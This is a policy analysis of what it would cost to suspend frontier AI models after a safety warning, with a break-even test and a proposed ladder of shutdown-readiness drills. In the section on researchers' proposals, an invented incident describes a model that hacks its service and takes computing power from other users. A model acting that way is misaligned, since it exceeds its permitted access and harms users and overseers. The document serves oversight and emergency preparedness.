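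Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's sales were running at roughly $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, at the end of November. They had barely moved in two months, according to the same report. OpenAI is privately held and doesn't publish full accounts, so this sales figure is less reliable than Anthropic's.

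The newest model brings in much less revenue than its publicity suggests. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, based on businesses that manage their AI spending through the payment company, reports that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models. Fable's true share may be lower because Ramp's sample leans towards technology firms. A different breakdown of Ramp's data that Willison relayed puts Fable's share at 8%.

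### What the models are worth to users

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Economists can measure it by offering people money to give the product up. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, found that American users wanted an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. They multiplied that by 82 million users and 12 months to get about $97 billion for 2024. For someone with a typical $20 subscription, $98 is almost $5 of net value for each dollar paid, though many of those users paid nothing.

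Estimates of AI's value at work usually start with the time it saves. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, reported that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. At $35 an hour, that time is worth about $330 a month. Ramp's median firm spent only $11.95 per employee on AI in July 2026, so a firm like that could be getting much more value from AI than it spends.

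But most of the money comes from firms that spend far more. About 11,900 large customers provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Among the top 1% of businesses in Ramp's data, the median spend was $7,400 per employee, enough to pay for 211 hours of work at $35 an hour. That is more than a full-time month, so these firms must be buying work that their staff would never have done, and their net gain per dollar is probably smaller. The central guess, which gives these customers more weight than households, is $2 of net value per dollar paid, with a range from $0.50 to $5.

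Revenue doesn't include free users, and ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion of them. Collis and Brynjolfsson's figure of $98 a month is $3.20 a day. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, which suggests a value of about $0.50 a day for a typical free user. The estimate leaves out Anthropic's free users because there is no published number, so it is somewhat too low for Claude.

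### How much a fallback would replace

Prices give some indication of what people lose when they switch from the newest model to an older one. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8. A customer who chose Fable for a job that would have used the same number of tokens on Opus must have thought the improvement was worth at least half the price paid. If each $1 spent on Fable brings $3 of value (the $1 paid plus $2 of net benefit), the improvement accounts for at least $0.50 of that, or 17%. A central figure of 20% is therefore on the cautious side, since some customers would have paid much more.

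If all of a company's models go offline, its competitors may not have enough capacity for all its users. Under the earlier assumptions about spare capacity, they would turn away about 42% of the displaced work if the company had 30% of the market. The rest would lose some quality by switching models, so 50% is a reasonable central estimate of the overall loss. With both Anthropic and OpenAI offline, the loss might be 80%, because Google's models and open-weight models could take only a small part of the work.

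The switching cost is the least certain input. Anthropic has about 250 customers that spend at least $10 million a year, another 1,650 that spend at least $1 million and another 10,000 that spend at least $100,000. If replacing Claude cost each customer in these groups $2 million, $300,000 and $50,000 respectively, the total would be about $1.5 billion.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
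| Newest model's share of its maker's sales | 8% | 11.4% | 23% |
| Net value per dollar paid | $0.50 | $2 | $5 |
| Net value to a free ChatGPT user, per day | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Value not replaced, newest-model suspension | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Value not replaced, whole-provider suspension | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Value not replaced, multi-provider suspension | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Cost if all of Anthropic's large customers switch | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |

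### The estimate

The first two rows of the grid below cover Anthropic, and the third covers Anthropic and OpenAI together. The grid assumes that no customers pay to switch during a four-hour suspension, a quarter of large customers do within three days, and all large customers do within three weeks. Moving to an older Claude model costs 5% as much as leaving Anthropic. Including OpenAI's customers raises the full switching cost in proportion to sales, to $2.4 billion.

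| Suspension | Four hours | Three days | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model | $2.5 million ($0.4–20 million) | $64 million ($14–430 million) | $390 million ($80 million–2.8 billion) |
| Whole provider | $55 million ($14–170 million) | $1.4 billion ($0.4–4.2 billion) | $8.5 billion ($2.2–26 billion) |
| Multi-provider | $220 million ($65–600 million) | $4.5 billion ($1.4–13 billion) | $30 billion ($9–84 billion) |

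The low end of each range uses the low value for every input, and the high end uses the high value. If the errors in those inputs are independent, the true cost would be less likely to fall near either end.

Here is the middle cell, a three-day suspension of all of Anthropic's models:

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Users' lost net value | $222 million × 2 × 50% × 3 days | $666 million |
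| Revenue that no company collects | $222 million × 50% × 3 days | $333 million |
| Switching | $1.5 billion × 25% | $375 million |
| Total | | $1,374 million |

Anthropic would lose up to $666 million in revenue over the three days. Half of that would go to its competitors, so only $333 million counts toward the total cost.

The scope of the suspension affects its cost more than any single input does. Over three weeks, withdrawing all of Anthropic's models costs about 22 times as much as withdrawing only the newest one. If all the models are withdrawn, the net value per dollar paid has the largest effect. Raising it from its low to its high value, with everything else unchanged, increases the three-week cost from $5 billion to $15.5 billion. The share that fallbacks can't replace has the next largest effect, increasing the cost from $5 billion to $12 billion.

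Free ChatGPT users account for about a third of the daily cost in the multi-provider row. An estimate based on revenue alone would leave them out.

#### Checking it against June

The June 2026 suspension offers a rough check on lost revenue. In May, Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year (Hammond, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*), or $129 million a day. If Fable had accounted for 11.4% of those sales and all its users had moved to Opus at half the price, Anthropic would have lost about $140 million over 19 days. That is 1.2% of its $11.555 billion revenue for the quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

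The real loss could have been lower, because subscribers were due to get Fable free until 22 June, or higher if the dispute made customers postpone other projects with Claude. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

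### Why the tenth day may not cost the same as the first

The grid uses the same daily loss throughout a suspension, which probably makes its totals too high for both short and long suspensions. In the first hours, people can do other work and catch up later, so the four-hour column is probably too high. After that, the daily loss falls as firms finish testing their replacements. If it halved each week, three weeks would cost as much as 12.25 days at the original rate, and the whole-provider total would drop from $8.5 billion to $5.6 billion.

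Daily losses rise where people have to do the model's work by hand. Staff can work late for a few evenings but not for three weeks, and a late answer to a customer or claimant often causes more work. If the daily loss rose by half each week, the total would be $12.6 billion.

Programmers would probably adapt quickly to a suspension, as some did in June, but an office with a growing backlog wouldn't. The average effect may be small, with the losses concentrated among the people least able to switch.

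Competitors that take in the suspended company's customers could also have to pay a premium for computing power at short notice, a cost the formula leaves out. Deutscher reports that Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 because demand exceeded its plans and it had to buy computing power this way.

### The company's loss is a different number

Anthropic could afford a long suspension. Three weeks without any sales would cost it about $4.7 billion, or 3% of the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that Sacra reports for the end of September. Its computing bills would continue. It owes $70.7 billion under its purchase and lease agreements in the 12 months from October 2026, or about $194 million a day.

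Losing customers permanently would hurt Anthropic far more. Its "customers can walk at any time", according to the full title of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue, only about two months of sales. The stock market valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). If a suspension permanently cost Anthropic 5% of its business and its value fell in proportion, shareholders would lose about $75 billion.

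The $75 billion loss is more than 50 times the estimated cost to society of a three-day suspension. Most of it would not be a loss to society, because competitors would gain the customers. But the people deciding whether to suspend the model would consider the full $75 billion, which may explain some of the companies' reluctance to act alone better than the lost sales do.

### Compared with earlier failures

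Three days without any of Anthropic's models would cost more than twice the $581 million potential loss reported for the AWS outage of October 2025. Three weeks would cost $8.5 billion, more than the lower estimates, around $5 billion, of the CrowdStrike failure's cost to the largest US firms. Suspending only the newest model would cost much less than either incident for the first few days.

These comparisons give little more than orders of magnitude. The earlier loss estimates come from other methods and cover other groups of victims. The grid also assumes that losses rise in proportion to spending, but a hospital might pay $5,000 a month for a tool that its discharge process can't run without, while a bank spends $1 million on summaries it could do without for a week. Neither the grid nor the earlier totals include a monetary value for injuries or deaths.

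### The break-even test

A suspension is worth its cost if it prevents a larger expected loss. Let C be the cost of the suspension, L the loss from the catastrophe it might prevent, and Δp the reduction in the probability of that catastrophe. The expected benefit is Δp × L, so the suspension is worthwhile if Δp is greater than C ÷ L.

If a suspension costs $2 billion (C) and the catastrophe it might prevent would cause a $1 trillion loss (L), the suspension is worth its cost only if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, so a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of at least $1 trillion.

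| Suspension | Cost | Break-even if L is $100 billion | If L is $1 trillion | If L is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model, three weeks | $390 million | 0.39 points | 0.039 points | 0.0039 points |
| Whole provider, three days | $1.4 billion | 1.4 points | 0.14 points | 0.014 points |
| Whole provider, three weeks | $8.5 billion | 8.5 points | 0.85 points | 0.085 points |
| Multi-provider, three weeks | $30 billion | 30 points | 3 points | 0.3 points |

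Few people have an intuition about a 0.2-point change in the risk of catastrophe, so it helps to treat Δp as the product of three numbers: the probability that the warning is right, the probability of a catastrophe if it is right and the model stays on, and the fraction of that risk a suspension would remove. If these are 10%, 5% and one half, Δp is 0.25 percentage points, just enough to justify a cost of $2 billion.

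The third answer depends heavily on what other models can do. If attackers could get nearly the same help from other models, as Anthropic argued in June, the suspension might remove only a tenth of the risk. Δp would then fall to 0.05 points, and the suspension would fail the test even if the warning were right.

The test also supports starting with a short suspension. Suppose a company withdraws all its models for three days and extends that to three weeks only if testers confirm the danger. If one warning in ten is correct and the testers reach the right answer within three days, the expected cost is $1.4 billion plus a tenth of the additional $7.1 billion, or about $2.1 billion. Committing to three weeks from the start would cost $8.5 billion, so it would have to reduce risk about four times as much to pass the test.

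### Objections to the test

L and Δp are guesses. Nobody has data on how often a jailbroken model leads to a mass-casualty attack, and an official who wants a particular answer can get it by changing L from $100 billion to $10 trillion. The test is still useful for cheap suspensions, where the threshold is so low that even a sceptic about AI risk might accept it. It is also useful for expensive ones, where supporters would have to say openly that they expect the suspension to cut the risk by several percentage points. It is least useful in between, where the decision depends on numbers that nobody can defend to within a factor of ten.

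False alarms add a cost that the formula omits. If one warning in ten is right, nine in ten suspensions will look needless afterwards, and people may ignore the next warning. Suppose a false alarm makes a company 5 percentage points less likely to carry out a later suspension worth $20 billion. The expected loss from a false alarm is then $1 billion, and a 90% chance of one adds $0.9 billion to the cost of suspending now. This raises the threshold in the $2 billion example from 0.2 to 0.29 points, so the suspension that passed at 0.25 points now fails.

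Users may also move to less careful providers. After the June suspension, some developers sent more work to Chinese open-weight models, though a new release accounts for part of the shift. If suspending a model lowers the risk from that model by 0.25 points but raises the risk elsewhere by 0.1, the true Δp is 0.15. It could be negative if the suspended model had the best safeguards on the market and its users, including the malicious ones, moved to models with none. A company can limit this movement by keeping its older models running, provided they don't share the fault, because customers who stay are still covered by its safeguards.

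## Drills that would show a company can pause

How disruptive a suspension is depends heavily on how well the fallback works and how quickly customers can move to it. A company can measure both before an emergency by running a readiness drill, which rehearses a suspension on paper or on live systems and compares the results with set targets. No AI company appears to have published the results of such a drill for a widely used model.

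### What researchers have proposed

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their 2023 framework from the way security teams handle computer break-ins. Its four stages are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer should write a response plan, decide who may order each measure, and train staff on incidents that are likely or would be severe, as well as on behaviour nobody has seen before. O'Brien and colleagues don't settle how to divide authority, but they mention the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to stop production.

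Two of the framework's three invented incidents end with the company withdrawing its model. In one, between 1 and 2 am, about 15% of the model's answers have nothing to do with what users asked. This exceeds the 3% limit on unsatisfactory answers, so the system automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By 5 am the night security team has concluded that somebody hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader checks the response plan and shuts the model down without asking them. Investigators later discover that the model had hacked the service and was taking computing power from other users' requests.

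This story would make a good tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an emergency without touching any systems. A company could read it to its night team and ask whether the team's leader has the authority to do the same.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls current responses to AI incidents "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and recommends table-top and operational exercises for the companies that build models and those that deploy them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) would include computing providers and government agencies in exercises. It also recommends following each incident with a review that blames nobody, so that the people closest to it speak honestly.

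*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests a method from safety engineering for developing scenarios. Analysts list the orders that keep a system safe, then work out how each could go wrong. For example, a shutdown order might come too late or miss one of the channels. Companies could give these scenarios to governments to use in exercises.

### The exercises so far

The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran its first AI exercise with private companies in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, SecurityWeek reported. CISA didn't disclose the details of the simulated incident, as is usual for such exercises. The agency held another exercise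 that September and used both to write a public guide to sharing information about AI incidents. It didn't publish scores.

Britain's AI Security Institute held "multiple exercises and briefings" in 2025 to help government teams coordinate faster in a crisis, according to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The review doesn't report what went wrong or whether the teams coordinated any faster.

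More informative results come from three exercises the institute developed with RAND Europe and the Canadian research centre Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through the exercise, an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared.

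The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. They couldn't assess FlowGPT independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. Acting against FlowGPT also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. These results are useful, but they concern ministers' decisions, not whether engineers could have carried out an order to withdraw the model.

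In the United States, RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a similar exercise, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. Running the same scenario four times helps distinguish a weakness in the plan from one group's poor performance.

#### What the companies report

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which parts of an emergency response they had in place. The options included a full live drill in the past year and a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, including inside the company. In the published table, only the Chinese company Z.ai ticked these boxes, and it ticked all the others too, but it gave no times or results.

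OpenAI chose "other" and wrote that it has response plans, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw an update quickly. It cited its 2025 reversal of the overly flattering GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI said at the time that the full reversal took about 24 hours, twice the limit in the institute's question. The company was replacing one version with another and taking care not to cause new faults, so it might go faster in an emergency, but only a test would show that.

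Anthropic also chose "other" and referred readers to its policies. It had given much the same answer to the Future of Life Institute in December 2025, when it still promised readiness exercises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", while Anthropic declined to comment (Curi 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). Much of the planning Curi describes concerns politics after a catastrophe, especially how to educate members of Congress, and wouldn't help an engineer find a forgotten copy of a model.

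One test of emergency capacity in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is whether emergency exercises with AI scenarios have taken place since 2024. A badly run exercise could satisfy this test as easily as a good one, but judging the quality of exercises is harder than counting them.

### What other industries learned from rehearsing

Google has run company-wide disaster tests since 2006. In one scenario, a simulated earthquake cut off its California headquarters, so other offices had to manage without it. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, wrote in 2012 about a test in which a data centre needed emergency fuel. Few people knew how to approve the purchase, and one employee offered to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card. An AI company's shutdown could stall similarly if the engineers are ready but nobody knows who may sign the order.

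Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off servers at random during office hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems. Because developers know this will happen, they have to write software that keeps working when a server fails. AI companies could likewise routinely cut off their own products' access to a model, so that engineers find missing fallbacks on an ordinary workday, before a real suspension.

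In a drill, an AI company should count the customers who confirm that they have switched, because the number of emails it sent is weak evidence of success. Product recalls use a similar measure. Under US Food and Drug Administration rules, a company recalling a product may have to check that its customers received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the danger, the checks cover anywhere from 2% of customers to all of them. Many food companies also practise by tracing a batch through their records. But when the US health department's inspector general bought 40 food products for a 2009 report, investigators could trace only five through every stage of the supply chain.

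Large US banks must write plans for their own orderly failure, and regulators can reject them. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly found the plans of five of the eight biggest banks inadequate and gave them until October to fix the faults. Banks had a reason to improve their plans because a regulator could eventually restrict their business, but an AI company that grades its own shutdown plan faces no such consequence.

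Every two years since 2011, electricity companies in North America have rehearsed together in GridEx, a simulated attack on the power grid that involves hundreds of organisations. Each company works on its own part of the emergency without touching live equipment, and the organisers publish general lessons but keep individual weaknesses confidential. Rival AI companies could use the same arrangement to rehearse a pause.

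Nuclear power has the clearest standards for passing a drill. US plants hold a full emergency exercise every two years. Federal inspectors grade the plant's staff, and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, grades state and local authorities. Staff have 15 minutes to recognise and declare an emergency, then another 15 to notify the authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tracks how often staff do these tasks correctly and on time. If a plant's success rate falls below 90% over two years, it gets extra scrutiny.

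### Does rehearsal improve performance?

Netflix had a real test in September 2014, when Amazon restarted many of its cloud servers to fix a security flaw. Amazon restarted 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of those 218 failed to come back. Netflix's software replaced them with little human help, and the company reported no downtime.

Drills only partly prepared Facebook for its six-hour outage in October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected its data centres from one another. Facebook's engineers said earlier drills helped them restore services without overloading the systems, but they had never rehearsed losing the whole network.

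Both companies were judging their own programmes, and neither could know what would have happened without the drills. Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence, though on narrower questions. In a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues, 17 operating-room teams faced 106 simulated emergencies. They missed 6% of the essential steps when they had checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples in a 2013 analysis and estimated that reviewing performance after a task improves later performance by about 25%. These results support written procedures and reviews, but they don't measure how much a yearly drill would speed up a model's withdrawal.

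Rehearsal can also turn into a formality. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and drew 22 detailed lessons. Officials hadn't finished acting on most of them when Covid-19 arrived. Exercises at nuclear plants became predictable to staff, and since 2011 regulators have required plants to vary the scenarios. A drill is worth repeating only if somebody changes the scenario and checks that the faults found last time have been fixed.

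### A ladder of six drills

A company could start with discussion-based drills and work up to drills on live systems, passing each one before moving to the next. The frequencies and pass marks below are proposals, not an existing standard.

| Drill | How often | Proposed pass marks |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top decision | Every three months | A recorded decision within 60 minutes of the alert, with the chief executive out of reach |
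| Inventory and contact test | Every three months | The list of channels accounts for every token the model generated that day, and staff reach all critical customers and partners within 60 minutes |
| Switch-off in a copy of the system | Before each launch, then monthly | No tokens from the model 10 minutes after the order |
| Redirecting 1% of live traffic, then 5% and 25% | Before each launch, then twice a year | The fallback answers 99% of redirected requests, and traffic returns to normal within 5 minutes of a stop order |
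| Announced hour-long suspension | Once a year | No traffic on the company's own channels after 15 minutes or on cloud platforms after 30, and the fallback answers 95% of requests |
| Joint exercise with cloud platforms and rivals | Once a year | Every platform withdraws a test model within 60 minutes of a night-time order, and rivals confirm a secure warning within two hours |

An hour is enough time for testers to try a jailbreak on several kinds of request. OpenAI already gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm about its internal systems. The 15-minute mark for the company's own channels is about how long Google's emergency control took to work worldwide in June 2025, once engineers had it ready. Anthropic took far longer to close its API a year later.

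In the inventory test, one team lists the model's copies and channels from its records while another looks for the model's traffic in server logs and bills. Any tokens not accounted for by the list point to a route the first team missed. In the copied system, someone who didn't write the shutdown procedure should carry it out without the model's help. That person should also run the shutdown command with the model's name left blank, to confirm that the command fails safely.

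#### Why 1% isn't enough

Redirecting 1% of live traffic tests whether the fallback gives real customers usable answers, but it barely tests capacity. In the earlier example, the newest model handled 20 units of work, and the older one handled 10 on servers with room for 12.5.

| Share of the newest model's traffic redirected | Total work for the older model | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2 units | 82% |
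| 5% | 11 units | 88% |
| 25% | 15 units | 120% |

The older model would pass the first two steps comfortably but fail the third unless engineers moved servers over from the newest model. They would also need to do this in a real suspension, so the 25% step tests a skill that the smaller steps don't.

#### Rehearsing with partners and rivals

For the joint exercise, a developer could place a small, harmless test model on every cloud platform and then order its removal without warning. Nobody would depend on the test model, so the drill could take place at 3 am on a public holiday. It would show whether each platform's night staff know whose orders to trust and which command to run.

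Rivals need to rehearse handling the warning and taking in displaced users. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that companies underinvest in this kind of coordination because everyone shares the benefits while a few bear the costs. Mengesha proposes that companies exchange their "if-then" plans in advance, including how they would decide what to do about a warning. In an exercise, each company could also tell an independent organiser how much extra traffic it could accept. The organiser would publish only the total, which would reduce the antitrust risk by keeping each company's capacity hidden from its rivals.

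#### Measuring surprises

A drill that reveals no problems may have been too easy. Organisers can check this by planting faults, such as an unlisted route to the model or a wrong phone number, and counting how many the staff find. Suppose they find 8 of the 10 planted faults and 12 real ones. If real faults are about as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real faults, so about three are still undiscovered. A reasonable pass mark would be finding 80% of planted faults, with a deadline for repairing each real fault found.

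### One drill from the first alert to the report

Suppose a developer offers its newest model through its own app and API and through two cloud platforms, A and B. Three weeks before a drill, it tells customers that each channel will lose the model for an hour on a Sunday morning. Outside organisers write the scenario. Staff on duty know the date but not what the emergency will be.

At 6:00 the organisers send the duty officer a message from a fictional researcher who has found a jailbreak that works on every dangerous subject. The examples in the message use harmless stand-ins, so nobody has to handle real instructions for a weapon. Testers try the technique on ten kinds of request and it works on nine. Meanwhile, an organiser playing the head of sales phones to ask for a delay until Monday because a large customer is about to sign a contract. The officer refuses, records why, and orders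 the suspension at 6:41.

| Time | Event | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:41 | The duty officer orders the suspension | 60 minutes after the alert | 41 minutes |
| 6:49 | The app and API stop serving the model | 15 minutes after the order | 8 minutes |
| 7:02 | Platform A stops | 30 minutes after the order | 21 minutes |
| 7:33 | Platform B stops | 30 minutes after the order | 52 minutes, missed |

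Platform B was late because its engineer wanted approval from a contract manager whose phone was off. The three channels averaged 27 minutes, which was within the target for cloud platforms, so a report that gave only the average would hide the failure.

Each channel reopens an hour after it closed. While the API channel is closed, customers send 400,000 requests for the suspended model. The fallback answers 372,000 of them, or 93%, which is below the 95% target. Of the 28,000 failures, 20,000 come from software with no fallback and 8,000 from a limit engineers had placed on redirected traffic. The company has to help some customers change their software and must also prepare more servers for the older model.

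Staff reach 38 of 40 critical customers within the hour. One of the other two is a hospital whose listed contact left in the spring. The organisers planted five faults, and staff find four of them and eight real ones. By the earlier calculation, about two real faults remain undetected, though five planted faults are too few for a precise estimate.

The participants meet that afternoon, while they still remember what they did. By Monday evening the organisers have a timeline from server logs and call records, which everyone involved can correct. A written report follows within 30 days, listing the three missed targets (platform B, the fallback and the critical customers), the cause of each, and a person and deadline for every repair. Within 90 days, the company repeats the parts it failed. It also asks platform B to change the contract so that one verified order from the developer is enough.

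### Objections to live drills

A live drill interrupts people's work. If a four-hour suspension of Anthropic's newest model costs $2.5 million, the central estimate, a one-hour drill would cost about $600,000, and probably less with notice. That average doesn't reflect the harm to a hospital that loses something urgent. The company could let safety-critical customers practise on a copy of the system, and give a named person the power to stop the drill at once. Tests can also go badly wrong, as in 1986, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test that its operators had continued after it became unstable. The drill therefore needs firm rules for stopping, and staff must feel free to use them.

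Suspending all the company's models for an hour would cost roughly $14 million by the same method, an expense that is hard to justify every year. Companies could instead rehearse a full suspension on paper and in a copy of the system, and use the newest-model drill to test the commands and contacts that both kinds of suspension would need.

Publishing drill results could help attackers. If they read that platform B takes 52 minutes to close, they would know where to go in an emergency. Withholding the platform's name until it has fixed the fault removes most of that risk. If everything were kept secret, customers couldn't judge whether they need a better fallback, and attackers might discover the slow platform anyway.

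It is harder to stop a company from staging a drill for show. It could choose an easy scenario, put its best engineers on duty and announce a success. Outsiders can limit this by choosing the scenario, setting the date at short notice, planting faults and writing down the pass marks beforehand. Announcing a suspension warns customers but also lets the company prepare, so it needs to be combined with unannounced table-top and contact tests.

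Drills are weakest at reproducing commercial pressure. The duty officer in the example knows that the large contract isn't really at stake and that the model will be back in an hour. Swiss authorities had spent years preparing a plan to wind up Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, they arranged for UBS to buy it instead. That may have been the right choice, but having a workable plan didn't commit them to using it.

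Organisers can make the pressure more realistic by giving executives actual revenue figures, inventing a rival's launch on the same day, or having a minister ask them to keep the model running. Even so, a successful drill is evidence only that a company can suspend a model, and its leaders may still choose not to. The drill affects their decision mainly by removing the excuse that nobody knows how to do it safely.

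### What an auditor could check

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) distinguishes examination, which looks at how a company behaves, from evaluation, which tests the model. A suspension drill requires examination because it tests the company's behavior. ARI's proposal would put a team of government examiners inside each company. Because they would already work there, these examiners could call a drill without giving the company time to prepare.

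An auditor could open an ordinary customer account on every channel and record when the model stops responding on each. The auditor could also check server logs to see whether the model was still generating tokens elsewhere, ask the night staff to name who may order a suspension, and read the contracts to see whether the cloud platforms must comply with such an order. After a drill, the auditor could phone customers directly. If 50 randomly chosen customers all confirm that they received the warning, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 94% of all customers did.

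The same statistics limit how much a few successful drills can prove. If a company passes ten in a row and each had the same chance of failure, that chance could still be as high as 26%. The passes are more convincing when the drills are difficult and the company fixes the problems they reveal.

An auditor could not check every copy of the model. Only someone with government clearance could test a shutdown on the military's classified networks, and no auditor could prove that there are no stolen or secret copies of the weights. An audit certificate should list the channels it covers so that customers don't assume it covers everything.

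Six companies have agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord. These auditors could do much of this work if the standards due in January 2027 require it. They would need to report to the board and the government as well as to the executives whose decisions they are checking.

For each drill, the company should publish:

- the date, the channels covered and who chose the scenario
- the pass marks, with proof that it set them beforehand
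- the time to a decision and the time to zero traffic on each channel, with partners' names withheld if necessary
- the share of requests the fallback answered and the share of critical customers reached
- the number of planted faults found, the targets missed and the deadline for each repair

The company can keep the jailbreak, customers' names and unfixed weaknesses confidential, provided the auditor sees them. It should also disclose any drills it cancelled or stopped early, and explain why. Otherwise it could start five drills, abandon four that were going badly and publish only the one that worked.
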